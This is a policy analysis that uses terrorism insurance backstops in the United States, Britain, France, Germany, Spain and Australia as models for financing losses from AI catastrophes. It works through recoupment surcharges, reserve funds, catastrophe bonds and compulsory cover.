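Congress first wrote the retention into the law as a dollar figure, starting at $10 billion. Since 2020 the Treasury has calculated it from insurers' deductibles. The Treasury Department's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) averages the premiums for 2022, 2023 and 2024, which gives $293.4 billion, and takes 20 percent of that, or about $58.7 billion. The same method gave about $53.3 billion for 2025. It should give about $62.5 billion for 2027, if insurers don't revise the premiums they have reported.

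The retention therefore rises whenever commercial insurance gets more expensive, even for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Webel calculated that an attack like Event B would have required no recoupment in 2022, when the retention was $42.7 billion, because the $44 billion insurers bore exceeded it. With the same split of losses, the surcharges would have been about $13 billion in 2025 and $20.5 billion in 2026, though Congress didn't vote on either increase.

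This indexing could have the opposite effect in an AI program. If the retention depended only on premiums for AI cover, it would start close to zero, and the state would have almost no duty to recover what it had spent. A legislature should first set the retention in dollars and link it to premiums only once insurers sell a substantial amount of AI cover.

### Who pays, and how fast

The surcharge applies to every policy in the lines the program covers. The Federal Insurance Office says customers must pay it even if they declined terrorism cover, and insurers must collect it even if they received no federal money. A bakery in Kansas could therefore help repay the Treasury for an attack on an office tower insured by a company the bakery has never dealt with.

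The insurers that received the money don't repay it themselves. Their undamaged competitors have to add the same surcharge, which helps these insurers recover because the competitors can't undercut them by leaving it out. The Secretary can vary the rate between types of insurance, and must consider the effect on city rents, small businesses and rural areas. But if the Secretary lowers the rate for one group, other surcharges have to make up the difference.

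Event A's $22.4 billion equals 6.9 percent of the premiums for 2025, but customers would notice the yearly rate, which depends heavily on the date of the attack. The law requires the Treasury to estimate the insured losses within 90 days. The surcharge then normally begins on the January 1 after the Treasury announces it, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Notification of recoupment*. For any attack since the start of 2024, the Treasury must collect all the mandatory surcharges by September 30, 2029.

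If Event A happened in June 2026 and the surcharge began the following January, the Treasury would have 33 months to collect it, at about 2.5 percent of premiums. A business that pays $100,000 a year for commercial insurance would owe about $2,500 more. If the same attack happened in December 2027 and the surcharge began in January 2029, the Treasury would have nine months and the rate would be about 9 percent. The regulation lets the Treasury start earlier to meet the deadline, which would lower the rate but charge businesses sooner after the attack.

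The House Financial Services Committee's renewal bill, the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), would change these dates. The Treasury would have until September 2031 to collect for attacks through 2029, and until September 2036 for attacks from 2031 onward. For attacks in 2030, it would have to collect 35 percent by the earlier date and the rest by the later one. The committee lists this as a technical amendment, but any law that extends the program to 2034 needs a similar change, because otherwise the Treasury would have to finish collecting for a 2030 attack before the attack happened.

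These dates make more sense as budgeting than as a plan for economic recovery. The Congressional Budget Office estimates how each bill will affect the deficit, usually over ten years, and surcharges collected within that period offset the payments it expects the program to make. There is little economic reason to give the Treasury 21 months to collect after an attack in December 2029 but more than five and a half years after one in January 2031.

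The 140 percent rate has the same origin. The *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2007* first set the rate above 100 percent, at 133, and introduced fixed deadlines. Webel notes that the 133 percent rate made that renewal budget-neutral in the budget office's estimate, and that the increase to 140 percent made the next renewal reduce the deficit. If the Treasury recovered the average dollar two and a half years after paying it out, a 40 percent markup would amount to interest of about 14 percent a year, far more than the government pays to borrow.

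### The case for collecting afterwards

Under this system, nobody has to estimate the odds of an attack or keep a large fund idle while waiting for one. So far, the program has never made a payment and customers have never owed a surcharge. After a medium-sized attack, the government would give insurers cash when they needed it, then recover the taxpayers' money through surcharges spread over several years and the whole commercial market.

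Critics object that the surcharge would arrive while businesses were still recovering and insurance prices were probably rising. The severity of this problem depends on the size of the surcharge. A surcharge of 2.5 percent for less than three years would be a minor burden, much smaller than the price increases that followed September 11. The $46 billion peak would equal 14 percent of a year's premiums, which could force some businesses to reduce their cover. Congress removed the 3 percent yearly limit on mandatory surcharges in 2007, and Webel warns that the deadline could produce high surcharges over a short time.

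Charging firms that did nothing to cause the attack is also unfair. The usual defense, that they benefited from the backstop without paying the government for it, does not apply to firms without terrorism cover, which made up between 20 and 40 percent of the market, judging by the Congressional Research Service's range of estimates. The main reason not to copy the American surcharge for AI is that developers are easier to charge than terrorists.

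A promise to collect later also depends on politicians who are not yet in office. After a disaster, business groups would ask Congress to pass a law delaying or canceling the surcharge. No one knows how well Congress would resist, since the mechanism has never been used.

Congress shows little interest in replacing recoupment. In January 2026 the House committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have required a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The amendment would also have shortened the renewal and reduced the government's share of losses, so the vote is weak evidence of what members thought about the fee. Recoupment is also popular with people who want new backstops. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) asked the Treasury to recommend a separate reinsurance program for cyber losses, with a recoupment mechanism to protect taxpayers.

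### Three bases for an AI surcharge

Suppose Event B were an AI catastrophe, and the state wanted to recover its $56 billion in seven yearly payments of $8 billion, with no markup. It could charge commercial insurance customers, AI developers or buyers of computing capacity. The insurance figure in the table is real, and the other amounts are assumptions chosen to show how a catastrophe could affect each source of money. Before the catastrophe, five developers earn a total of $200 billion a year from AI, and buyers spend $500 billion a year on computing capacity. Afterwards, the developer responsible goes bankrupt and its rivals lose customers, so developers' total revenue falls to $80 billion a year. Spending on computing capacity halves to $250 billion.

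| Who pays | Yearly base before | Rate needed | Yearly base after | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial insurance customers | $327 billion | 2.4% | $327 billion | 2.4% |
| AI developers, on their AI revenue | $200 billion | 4% | $80 billion | 10% |
| Buyers of computing capacity | $500 billion | 1.6% | $250 billion | 3.2% |

**Commercial insurance** is the most dependable base for the surcharge. Insurers already know how to report these premiums and would still collect them if the AI industry collapsed. But the surcharge would make victims pay for the damage. A hospital chain that had lost three weeks of income to an AI-assisted attack would pay more for its insurance. Developers would pay the surcharge only on their own policies, so they would have no reason to be more careful.

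A levy on **developers' revenue** puts the cost on the companies that control the risk and on their customers. But that revenue shrinks most after the worst catastrophes, and it could almost disappear for a time if regulators ordered several widely used models offline.

AI revenue is also hard to define. A company that includes AI in a search engine or an office software subscription has to decide how much of the price to attribute to AI, and it will choose a low figure if the state taxes that part. Audited accounts, such as those a company must publish before selling shares, show total revenue but don't necessarily list AI revenue separately. A developer that gives its models away may have almost no revenue to charge, even if criminals use those models. The state could charge foreign developers on their sales to domestic customers, but it would struggle to collect from a company with no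 local office.

A charge on **computing capacity** would reach some developers that a revenue charge misses, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of hardware whether or not the developer sells the result. A few companies sell most of the advanced chips, so the state would have few accounts to check. But a university that models the climate would pay the same rate as a developer training a dangerous model, and a company that had bought its chips before the catastrophe would pay nothing on them. Buyers could also build their data centers abroad. A high spending threshold would exempt the university but wouldn't solve the other problems.

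None of these charges would reward careful developers, because the rates depend on size, not safety. Developers' revenue is still the best main base, since it at least keeps the cost within the industry that creates the risk. The state should limit the yearly rate and accept that taxpayers will carry the debt for longer. It could recover whatever developers can't repay within a set number of years through a small surcharge on commercial insurance, but should exempt businesses that suffered uninsured losses in the catastrophe.

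### A bankrupt developer and its rivals

The state should first use its right of recovery against the developer responsible. In the example, that developer is bankrupt, and uncompensated victims collect before the state does. If the state eventually recovers $10 billion, the four surviving rivals face a debt of $46 billion that they didn't cause.

At the depressed revenue of $80 billion a year, a surcharge capped at 3 percent would raise $2.4 billion a year and take 19 years to repay the debt. If revenue returned to $200 billion, the same rate would raise $6 billion a year and repay the debt in less than eight years. A three-year deadline, similar to what the American program might impose, would require a surcharge of about 19 percent of the depressed revenue. That could bankrupt a second developer and leave the other three with an even larger share of the debt.

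Rivals should arguably pay something, because developers that may have to pay for each other's disasters, as American nuclear operators may, have a reason to support common safety rules and to report competitors that ignore them. It is uncertain whether AI developers would behave this way. They might equally use the shared debt to argue for keeping new companies out of the market, or lobby to cancel it. A company that spent heavily on safety would also pay the same rate as one that had avoided disaster only by luck.

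The state should therefore base the repayment timetable on the investigation and the market rather than the budget calendar. It could wait until investigators establish whether an AI system caused the loss, then charge developers a fixed maximum rate for up to, say, 15 years. It should also replace the 40 percent markup with its actual borrowing cost. On a $46 billion debt, the markup would add $18.4 billion to the rivals' bill.

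## Collect money before the event: Pool Re's fund, Treasury fee and catastrophe bonds

A government that doubts it could collect from AI developers for 15 years after a catastrophe could charge them beforehand instead. Britain collects money in advance for terrorism losses. Insurers have paid premiums to Pool Re every year since 1993, and by March 31, 2026, those premiums and the returns on them had grown into a £7.4 billion fund. The fund pays claims before the government does, so only a very large attack would cost taxpayers anything. But the fund took 33 years to build, with few large claims in that time.

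### A mutual with the Treasury behind it

At the end of March 2026, Pool Re belonged to 114 member insurers, including Lloyd's syndicates and captives. It reinsured £1.9 trillion of commercial property and £0.4 trillion of business interruption cover. Members charge their customers for terrorism insurance, pay Pool Re a premium, and receive a dividend when it makes a profit.

The government has more influence than this ownership suggests. The Treasury can nominate one director, Pool Re can't pledge its assets to anyone else without the Treasury's consent, and official statisticians count the company as part of central government. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which checks that insurers have enough capital, sets Pool Re's requirement at zero because the company can draw on public money.

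### The order of payment

The table shows who would have paid after an attack on March 31, 2026. It assumes that the attack uses up every member's retention.

| Source of money | Band of total loss | Most it can pay | Pays on a £5 billion loss | Pays on a £15 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' retentions | First £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
| Pool Re's fund, first part | £0.45 billion to £1 billion, less the bond's share | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion | £0.45 billion |
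| Catastrophe bond | One-third of losses from £0.7 billion to £1 billion | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion | £0.10 billion |
| Private retrocession | £1 billion to £3.75 billion | £2.75 billion | £2.75 billion | £2.75 billion |
| Pool Re's fund, the rest | £3.75 billion to £10.74 billion | £6.99 billion | £1.25 billion | £6.99 billion |
| Money credited to Pool Re at the Treasury | £10.74 billion to £13.11 billion | £2.37 billion | Nothing | £2.37 billion |
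| Treasury loan | Above £13.11 billion | No limit | Nothing | £1.89 billion |

The fund pays for losses both below and above the layer that private reinsurers cover, and it shares a layer with the bond. If losses came to £850 million, members would pay £452 million, bond investors £50 million and the fund £348 million.

A real attack would probably leave some retentions unused, because each insurer has its own. Suppose a £1 billion loss fell on insurers with combined retentions of only £150 million. Investors would still pay £100 million, but the fund would pay £750 million instead of about £450 million. The private reinsurers' layer would still begin at £1 billion, because their contract counts all members' losses, including those they bear themselves. The reinsurers also limit their cover for lost trade without physical damage to £25 million, so the fund would pay most of Pool Re's share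 if a long police cordon closed a city center.

The £2.37 billion at the Treasury is the total of the fees Pool Re has paid for the guarantee since 2001. The Treasury credits this money to Pool Re and would pay it out before lending anything. But it isn't an asset on Pool Re's balance sheet, and Pool Re describes the fee as a boost to the public finances. The Treasury would therefore have to find £2.37 billion in cash after an attack. Pool Re includes this sum in the £13.1 billion that it says protects taxpayers, which is reasonable in that insurers have already paid it. Even so, the government would start paying out once losses reached £10.74 billion, not £13.11 billion. Pool Re's accounts also show that it owes the Treasury £503 million under the guarantee agreement, so not all of the fund is available to pay claims.

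### What the Treasury charges

The fee has two parts:

Fee = 50% of the year's premiums + 25% of the year's surplus

The surplus is Pool Re's profit after tax, before deducting the Treasury's quarter. In the year to March 2026, the premium part came to £131.9 million and the surplus part to £101.2 million, a total of £233.1 million. Members receive another quarter of the surplus as a dividend, and the fund keeps the remaining half.

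The fee and the private retrocession together cost £285 million that year, more than the £267 million members paid in premiums. Pool Re still made a profit because its investments earned £493 million. A mature fund can pay for its protection with investment income, but a new AI fund would have almost none, so charges on the same scale would take about three-quarters of its premiums and leave little to build the reserve.

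The British agreement partly deals with this problem by charging a fee only when Pool Re's funds exceed £1 billion. The exemption helps a young fund grow, but it also means the government charges nothing when it is most likely to have to pay. An AI scheme could instead record the fee as a debt from the first year and collect it once the fund reached a set size.

The Treasury and Pool Re have revised the terms several times. The members' dividend dates from January 2015, a review completed in early 2022 extended the unlimited guarantee, and another revision took effect in April 2025. The fee has also grown much larger. Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025) puts the total paid from 2001 to March 2025 at £2.14 billion. The charges for the two years to March 2026, about £448 million, make up almost a fifth of the total paid by then.

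It is hard to say whether the Treasury's £233 million fee is fair. Private reinsurers charge Pool Re £46.4 million a year for £2.75 billion of cover, or about 1.7 pence per pound. At that rate, the Treasury's fee would buy nearly £14 billion of cover, and cover against more remote losses should cost less per pound. But the Treasury promises to lend without limit, which no private company offers to do. The surplus part of the fee also depends more on investment returns than on the terrorist threat, so the Treasury earns more when shares and bonds do well.

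### If Pool Re used the guarantee

The top layer is a Treasury loan, which would be about £6.9 billion after a £20 billion attack. If premiums stayed at £267 million a year and Pool Re spent all of them on the debt, repayment would take about 26 years, even without interest or new claims. The Treasury's fee would stop in the meantime, because Pool Re's fund would be below £1 billion.

The agreement specifies when Pool Re must repay, but Pool Re and the Treasury would settle the details at the time. In certain circumstances, the Treasury would lose its right to repayment if the agreement ended. The Treasury has a floating charge, which gives it a claim on whatever assets Pool Re owns if the company defaults, but the fund would be empty by then. Repayment would therefore depend mainly on insurers staying in the mutual while their premiums went toward an old debt, and some might leave.

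American taxpayers are better protected for the part of the loss that the Treasury must recover by law, because the surcharge applies to every commercial policy in the covered lines and has a deadline. The British arrangement is more flexible and avoids charging businesses heavily just after an attack. For AI, the members might be a handful of developers, so letting them leave without repaying would be a serious flaw in the agreement.

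### One contract per insurer

Until March 2025, Pool Re reinsured terrorism risk one policy at a time. Insurers reported each quarter which risks they had passed on, and paid a fixed tariff. According to Pool Re's *Members Note*, which explained the planned reform to insurers, the rate for property damage depended on which of four postcode zones the building was in. It did not depend on how close together an insurer's covered buildings were, so two insurers covering similar buildings in the same zone paid the same, even if all the buildings one of them covered were on a single street, where one bomb could damage them all.

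Since April 1, 2025, each insurer has had one yearly contract. It covers the insurer's total losses from certified attacks that begin during the year, above a retention. Insurance companies call this an aggregate excess-of-loss treaty. It changed several things:

- Pool Re uses a model of terrorism losses to set one price for everything the insurer covers. The price can therefore reflect buildings that stand close together.
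- Each insurer has one yearly retention for non-conventional attacks, such as biological or cyber attacks, and another for conventional ones. The most it can have to bear in a year is the higher of the two.
- Pool Re sets a minimum retention, and an insurer that chooses a higher one pays a lower premium.
- Insurers report their exposure once a year instead of every quarter.

Insurers must still reinsure all their eligible terrorism business with Pool Re, so that they can't keep the low-risk buildings and pass on only the high-risk ones.

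A small attack in London shows how the yearly retention works. On March 23, 2026, arsonists set fire to three ambulances at a synagogue in Golders Green and damaged the building. The Treasury certified the attack as terrorism, but Pool Re paid nothing because the loss was well below the insurer's retention. The claim still counted toward the retention, so if there had been a second attack in the same contract year, the insurer would have had to cover less of that loss before Pool Re paid. The contract year ended eight days later, on March 31.

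The reform quickly moved risk to private insurers, raising members' combined retentions from £275 million to £452 million in the first year and £536 million from April 2026. Members chose much of this increase in return for lower premiums. These retentions are small compared with a £13 billion tower, but they determine who pays for the most likely attacks.

An AI scheme needs this kind of pricing even more than Pool Re does. Insurers can see on a map that two buildings share a street, but a bank in Leeds and a hospital in Bristol may depend on the same AI model without their insurer knowing. A fixed rate per policy would not reflect that shared risk.

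### The catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets investors who aren't insurance companies take part of the risk. Pool Re sells its bonds through a separate company, Baltic PCC Limited, which holds the investors' money as security. Pool Re pays them a yearly spread on top of ordinary interest. If certified losses reach the bond's layer, Pool Re takes some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond matures.

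Pool Re issued its first terrorism bond in 2019. A later three-year bond matured on March 7, 2025, and the replacement began on April 1, so Pool Re had no bond cover for more than three weeks. It now plans to issue a bond every year, with overlapping terms.

| | Third bond | Fourth bond |
|---|---|---|
| Cover begins | April 1, 2025 | April 1, 2026 |
| Matures | March 31, 2028 | April 6, 2029 |
| Principal | £100 million | £100 million |
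| Yearly spread | 5.90% | 5.50% |
| Pays | One-third of losses from £700 million to £1 billion | The same |

Together, the bonds now cover two-thirds of that layer. If a £1 billion loss used up every retention under the April 2026 terms, members would pay £536 million, bond investors £200 million and the fund the remaining £264 million.

Pool Re placed the fourth bond on March 30, 2026, during the war in Iran, and reports that investors showed more interest than before, even at the lower spread. At a spread of 5.5 percent, investors would break even if they lost everything about once in 18 years. They also want a profit, so they must believe that losses above £700 million are much rarer than that. The private retrocession costs far less per pound of cover, but it starts at a higher level of losses, which is less likely to be reached.

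To judge the odds, an investor has to be able to model three things:

1. Where the insured buildings are, and what they are worth.
2. How much damage a given attack would do at each place.
3. How often terrorists will attempt such an attack and succeed.

Insurers can answer the first question well from their records, and engineers can estimate the effects of a bomb of a given size. The estimate of frequency is the weakest because attackers choose their targets and change their methods. Pool Re has worked on that estimate for years to set its own prices. Its staff score sites by terrorists' intent and capability, and have reviewed the model's attack scenarios with government officials, companies and academics. Even so, its chief underwriting officer says terrorism is still less familiar to bond investors than natural disasters.

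The bonds are more secure than the retrocession because investors have already handed over their money, whereas Pool Re depends on 65 companies to honor the retrocession after an attack. But the amounts are still small, so the bonds have mainly shown so far that investors will take terrorism risk. Pool Re says its £200 million of bonds is more than any other terrorism pool has, but it would cover only 2 percent of a £10 billion loss.

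Modelers have much less to work with for AI. Most AI losses would fall under policies that don't mention AI, so insurers can't yet list their AI exposures the way they can list buildings.

### A good record with small losses

Pool Re has paid £634 million in claims without calling on the guarantee. In the nine years before April 2025, it had one claim, for £787,000. Members received £597 million in dividends between 2016 and 2025, almost as much as Pool Re has ever paid in claims. The Treasury has received nearly four times the claims total in cash terms.

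Pool Re restored cover that reinsurers had abandoned, and insurers and their customers have paid for it without a public cash subsidy. The Treasury guarantee went unused mainly because losses were small, although Pool Re presents this as proof of the model's strength. A bomb much larger than the one at Bishopsgate in 1993 would have left the new mutual in debt to the Treasury for decades. The scheme's record is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with a catastrophe, or how willingly insurers would repay a Treasury loan.

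A large fund also has to keep its value when it is needed. Pool Re invests mostly in bonds, with about a tenth of its portfolio in shares, and warns that a financial crisis could coincide with a large claim. An AI reserve should avoid shares in AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, because a catastrophe could make them lose value just as claims arrived. Even a broad index fund would hold many of these shares.

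### How long an AI reserve would take

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound, Pool Re's fund is worth about $10 billion. That would cover the smallest of the three AI losses considered earlier, but only a tenth of the $100 billion loss and one percent of the $1 trillion loss.

If developers pay the same amount at the end of each year, and the fund earns a return of *r* after tax and expenses, the time needed is:

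Years = ln(1 + *r* × target ÷ yearly contribution) ÷ ln(1 + *r*)

The table assumes a 4 percent return and no claims, government fee or reinsurance costs. It compares the contributions with the $200 billion of yearly AI revenue assumed for the five developers in the surcharge example. The first row uses Pool Re's premium income, converted to dollars.

| Yearly contribution | Share of revenue | Years to $10 billion | Years to $100 billion | Years to $1 trillion |
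|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.36 billion | 0.2% | 19 | 64 | 120 |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 9 | 41 | 95 |
| $5 billion | 2.5% | 2 | 15 | 56 |
| $10 billion | 5% | 1 | 9 | 41 |

Developers could build a fund the size of Pool Re's in two years by contributing 2.5 percent of their revenue. At the same rate, a $100 billion fund would take 15 years. If revenue tripled to $600 billion and stayed there, contributions would reach $15 billion a year and the $100 billion fund would take about six years. No plausible contribution would build a trillion-dollar fund soon enough to be useful.

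The harder problem is a loss that comes early. At $5 billion a year, the fund would hold $15.6 billion after three years. A $10 billion loss then would leave $5.6 billion and delay the $100 billion target by about two years, which is tolerable. A $100 billion loss would empty the fund, and the government would have to lend the other $84.4 billion. At 4 percent interest, developers paying $5 billion a year would need almost 29 years to repay the loan and another 15 to rebuild the fund.

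Even that assumes the catastrophe doesn't reduce developers' revenue. If revenue fell to $80 billion, as in the surcharge example, the 2.5 percent contribution would raise only $2 billion a year. That is less than the annual interest of about $3.4 billion, so the debt would grow until revenue recovered.

Nobody knows how likely a major loss is before the fund is full. If the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would be a 14 percent chance of one during the 15 years needed to fill the fund. At 3 percent a year, the chance would be 37 percent. The risk may also rise as AI systems become more capable, so the amount needed could grow while the fund is being filled, a problem Pool Re never faced on such a scale.

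Collecting early still has an advantage over recoupment, because a developer that causes a catastrophe would have paid into the reserve for as long as it was in business. Under recoupment, it may go bankrupt and leave its rivals with the bill. If the government could measure how developers' safeguards differ, it could also charge those with weaker safeguards more while they still had time to improve them.

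A reserve of $10 billion to $20 billion is therefore realistic within a few years, and could pay for smaller catastrophes without public money. To cover a $100 billion loss, the government would have to provide the guarantee from the first day and carry most of the risk for a decade or more. It should agree on the repayment terms in advance, including what a developer owes if it leaves the scheme, because it would have little bargaining power once the fund was empty.

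## Get insurers and businesses to take part

A backstop reinsures insurance policies, so it doesn't help a business that has no policy covering the loss. In the United States, if the owner of an otherwise fully insured office tower had declined terrorism cover, the Treasury would pay nothing if an attack destroyed it. By the Federal Insurance Office's measure, owners had accepted terrorism cover for only 41 percent of insured commercial property in 2025.

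To raise the take-up rate (the share of eligible buyers who have the cover), governments can make insurers offer it, forbid them to exclude it, make them join a pool, or make customers pay for it. WTW's *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), a broker's survey of 13 national schemes, lists only the American and Danish schemes as compulsory for insurers in every case. But six of the 13 countries require insurers to cover terrorism in at least some kinds of policy. Britain neither makes its scheme compulsory for insurers nor requires them to cover terrorism.

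### The American offer

American insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, but the law sets no price and customers may turn the cover down. An insurer that does not want the risk can charge more, decline to insure a building at all, or exclude nuclear, biological and chemical attacks where state law allows.

The Federal Insurance Office measures take-up in four ways. The table leaves out workers' compensation and captive insurers. A policy's limit is the most it can pay.

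| Share with terrorism cover | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of policies | About 80% | 79% | 76% |
| By premium | 63% | 58% | 56% |
| By property limits | 75% | 51% | 41% |
| By liability limits | 68% | 59% | 77% |

Counting policies gives a small firm the same weight as a large one, and small firms usually accept the cover. About 90 percent of the package policies they tend to buy included it. Property limits are a better guide to how much of a large loss insurers would pay, and they have fallen furthest. But the fall may be partly an artifact of the data, because property take-up dropped ten points in one year while liability take-up rose eighteen, which is a lot for customers' decisions alone to explain. A Treasury advisory committee has also suggested that some firms moved their cover to other kinds of insurer.

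High prices don't seem to be the reason most firms refuse terrorism cover. Where insurers charged for it inside an ordinary policy, the charge averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 percent of the premium from 2023 to 2025. Insurers charged nothing extra on almost a third of their business. Likely targets pay much more. They often buy a separate terrorism policy, which cost $554 per $1 million of cover in 2025, compared with $27 for cover inside an ordinary policy.

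Workers' compensation insurance in the United States must cover terrorism, so take-up is 100 percent, and it serves as a test of how insurers respond to compulsion. If they found the requirement intolerable, they would turn employers away, and more employers would end up in the residual market, where states divide among insurers the employers that none of them wants to cover. That market's share of premiums stayed between 4 and 6 percent from 2007 to 2024. The share of businesses insuring themselves rose only slightly, from 23.9 percent in 2007 to 26.1 percent in 2022. Insurers have tolerated the requirement, but they had a federal backstop throughout.

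### France: compulsory cover before the backstop

France has required terrorism cover in non-life policies since 1986, according to Satec's *French GAREAT insurance pool*. Reinsurers excluded terrorism after September 11 and a factory explosion in Toulouse that same month. Most American insurers passed the exclusion on to their customers, but French insurers couldn't because of this requirement. The French market opened a pool called GAREAT on January 1, 2002.

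GAREAT covers property damage and business interruption. According to Artemis, its members bear the first €500 million of a loss, private reinsurers pay the next €2.3 billion, and the state reinsurer CCR pays everything above €2.8 billion. CCR's cover has a government guarantee and no upper limit.

Atlas Magazine describes an earlier renewal that had separate terms for smaller properties. Insurers could add together their losses on properties insured for less than €20 million, and the state's unlimited cover began once the total reached €20 million. An AI scheme could use a similar rule to protect small insurers from the gap that the American program trigger leaves.

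The state collects little for terrorism cover. CCR's turnover in 2025 was €1.878 billion, and terrorism cover brought in 4.6 percent of that, or about €86 million, according to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)* (2026). Nearly all the rest came from natural disaster cover.

French businesses can't drop terrorism cover from their property policies to save money, so about as many have it as have property insurance. GAREAT told WTW that it had paid claims in the previous year.

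### Germany: a voluntary insurer for large firms

Germany does not require insurers or businesses to take part. Sixteen insurers and reinsurers founded Extremus in 2002, after the government refused to accept that terrorism cover would disappear. Most other schemes reinsure insurers, but Extremus sells policies directly to large firms. Since January 2026, it has accepted new customers only if they insure at least €50 million of property and income, up from €25 million. Smaller firms buy from ordinary insurers.

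Under the arrangement that ran to the end of 2024, Extremus and its private backers could pay up to €2.52 billion a year, and the state guaranteed a further €5.98 billion, according to StrategicRisk's *The German terrorism risk backstop has been given state backing*. A new five-year guarantee began in January 2025.

Premiums give a rough idea of demand. Extremus's chief executive, Jörg Stapf, told WTW that early projections of annual premiums reached €500 million or more. The company collected just over €100 million in 2003, still its record. By 2016 its revenue had fallen to €43.8 million because Lloyd's of London kept undercutting it, even though Extremus had gained 200 contracts in ten years (brand eins' *Insuring against the worst*). Stapf says premiums have grown since 2017.

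Extremus's claims have been very small. The truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 damaged one insured stall, and the loss was below the €50,000 deductible. The largest payment Stapf describes is €680,000, after bombs hit the Borussia Dortmund football team's bus in April 2017 and the organizers postponed a match. Investigators later found that the bomber had wanted to profit from a fall in the club's share price. Extremus still paid, because its policy covered terrorist threats and the threat was credible when the organizers made their decision. An AI policy could likewise cover losses from a threat that was credible when the policyholder acted on it.

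### Spain: a surcharge nobody can refuse

In Spain, a public insurer, the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, covers terrorism together with floods, earthquakes and other extraordinary events. Private insurers add a surcharge to ordinary policies and pass the money to the Consorcio. If one of these events damages what the policy covers, the Consorcio pays the customer directly. Insurers don't have to cover terrorism themselves, and everyone with an ordinary policy in the covered lines is protected. The state guarantees the Consorcio without a fixed limit. The Consorcio has paid for bombings by the Basque group ETA and for the Madrid train bombings of 2004, but WTW records no terrorism payments in the year before its survey.

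An example shows what Spain gains by removing the choice. Suppose 1,000 firms own one building each. Attacks cost an average of €10,000 a year for each of the 100 buildings in city centers and €1,000 a year for each of the other 900. An insurer that charged every firm the same price would need €1,900 a year from each to cover these losses, before expenses and the cost of capital.

If the firms can refuse, many of the 900 will, because €1,900 is nearly twice what the cover is worth to them. If all of them refuse, the insurer collects €190,000 from the city firms and expects to pay them €1 million, so it has to raise its price to about €10,000. Economists call this adverse selection, which means that the customers most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy.

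Spain prevents it by charging everyone. The surcharge rate depends on the kind of property, not its location, so in the example each low-risk firm would pay €900 more than its expected loss, and each city firm would pay €8,100 less than its expected loss.

Extremus tries to prevent it by charging each firm for its own risk. Its underwriters add up the insured property within 200 meters of each building. According to brand eins, prices in 2016 ran from 0.03 to 0.3 per thousand of the insured value. A €100 million building on a rural heath cost about €3,300 a year to insure, while one at the highest rate would have cost €30,000. Underwriters also considered what a firm did, and charged a rural metalworking company more than twice the usual price because it supplied an arms manufacturer.

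This works only for differences that the insurer can see. One Extremus underwriter admitted to making "a lot of gut decisions". A rival with better information could take the customers that Extremus overcharged and leave it with those it undercharged. The fall in Extremus's revenue doesn't show whether this happened or whether Lloyd's was cheaper for everyone.

American firms show less adverse selection than theory might suggest. The Federal Insurance Office found that firms in 26 large metropolitan areas had terrorism cover for 50 percent of their insured property by value in 2025, compared with 52 percent in the rest of the country. Places of worship do fit the theory. Weighted by premium, 72 percent of them had terrorism cover, compared with 58 percent of policyholders overall, even though it took a larger share of their premium (3.6 percent against 2.2 percent).

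### Australia: compulsory cover, optional reinsurance

Australia's 2003 law requires insurers to ignore terrorism exclusions once the government declares a terrorist incident, though the other terms of the policy still apply. It covers policies for commercial property, the related lost income, and an owner's or occupier's liability to the public. Insurers can choose whether to reinsure this risk with the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), a public body. Almost all commercial property insurers do, and ARPC had 231 of them in June 2025, with AUD 413 million of premiums.

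The figures below come from WTW and show the order of payment in June 2025.

| Source of money | Most it can pay |
|---|---|
| Insurers' retentions | AUD 0.2 billion in total |
| ARPC's own money, first part | AUD 0.35 billion |
| Private retrocession | AUD 2.15 billion |
| ARPC's remaining assets | AUD 1.16 billion |
| Government guarantee | AUD 10 billion |

If an AUD 5 billion loss used up every retention, the government would have to pay about AUD 1.1 billion. ARPC has never paid a terrorism claim. The government has declared two terrorist incidents. The first, the Martin Place siege in Sydney in 2014, cost insurers less than their retentions. The second was the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, and insurers were still assessing its losses in January 2026.

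ARPC charges an insurer 16 percent of its premium for a property in the most densely populated postcodes and 2.6 percent in the least. Insurers set their own prices for customers, so they can charge less for a country warehouse than for a city tower. Compulsory cover therefore doesn't require the flat price that Spain uses.

### The case for letting firms refuse

A voluntary scheme lets a firm bear the risk itself, which may be the right choice for one with a remote warehouse and plenty of cash. It also spares poor regions from subsidizing insurance for offices in rich ones. Competition helps customers, as it did in Germany when Lloyd's cut its prices. High prices for crowded sites can also lead firms to spread out, which a flat surcharge would not do.

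The German Finance Ministry began weighing this choice in 2022. It studied a state reinsurer, compulsory terrorism insurance, and paying victims from public money after an attack, then decided to keep Extremus. This account comes from Stapf, who has an obvious interest in the result, but the ministry did then give a longer guarantee than before.

Insurers may also join a pool voluntarily. Austria offers no state guarantee and doesn't require insurers to cover terrorism, yet insurers with about 99 percent of the property market belong to its terrorism pool. But the pool pays at most €5 million a year on each policy and €200 million in total. Few insurers would volunteer so readily to provide enough cover to matter in an AI catastrophe.

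The argument for letting firms choose whether to buy insurance is also weaker if the government would rescue uninsured firms anyway. A firm that expects a rescue can save the premium by going uninsured and leave taxpayers with the loss.

### Whom to compel for AI

The terrorism schemes can compel only insurers and potential victims to take part. An AI scheme could also compel the few developers who create much of the risk for millions of firms, so a government can choose among three groups.

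| | Developers must insure | Insurers must include AI losses | Surcharge on all property policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A few developers | Every insurer in the chosen lines | Everyone with property insurance |
| Can victims collect if the developer is abroad or unknown? | Often not | Yes, under their own policies | Yes, from the scheme |
| Does it make developers more careful? | Yes, if insurers price the risk well | Not directly | No |
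| Are people without a policy covered? | Yes, if they can prove their claim | No | No |

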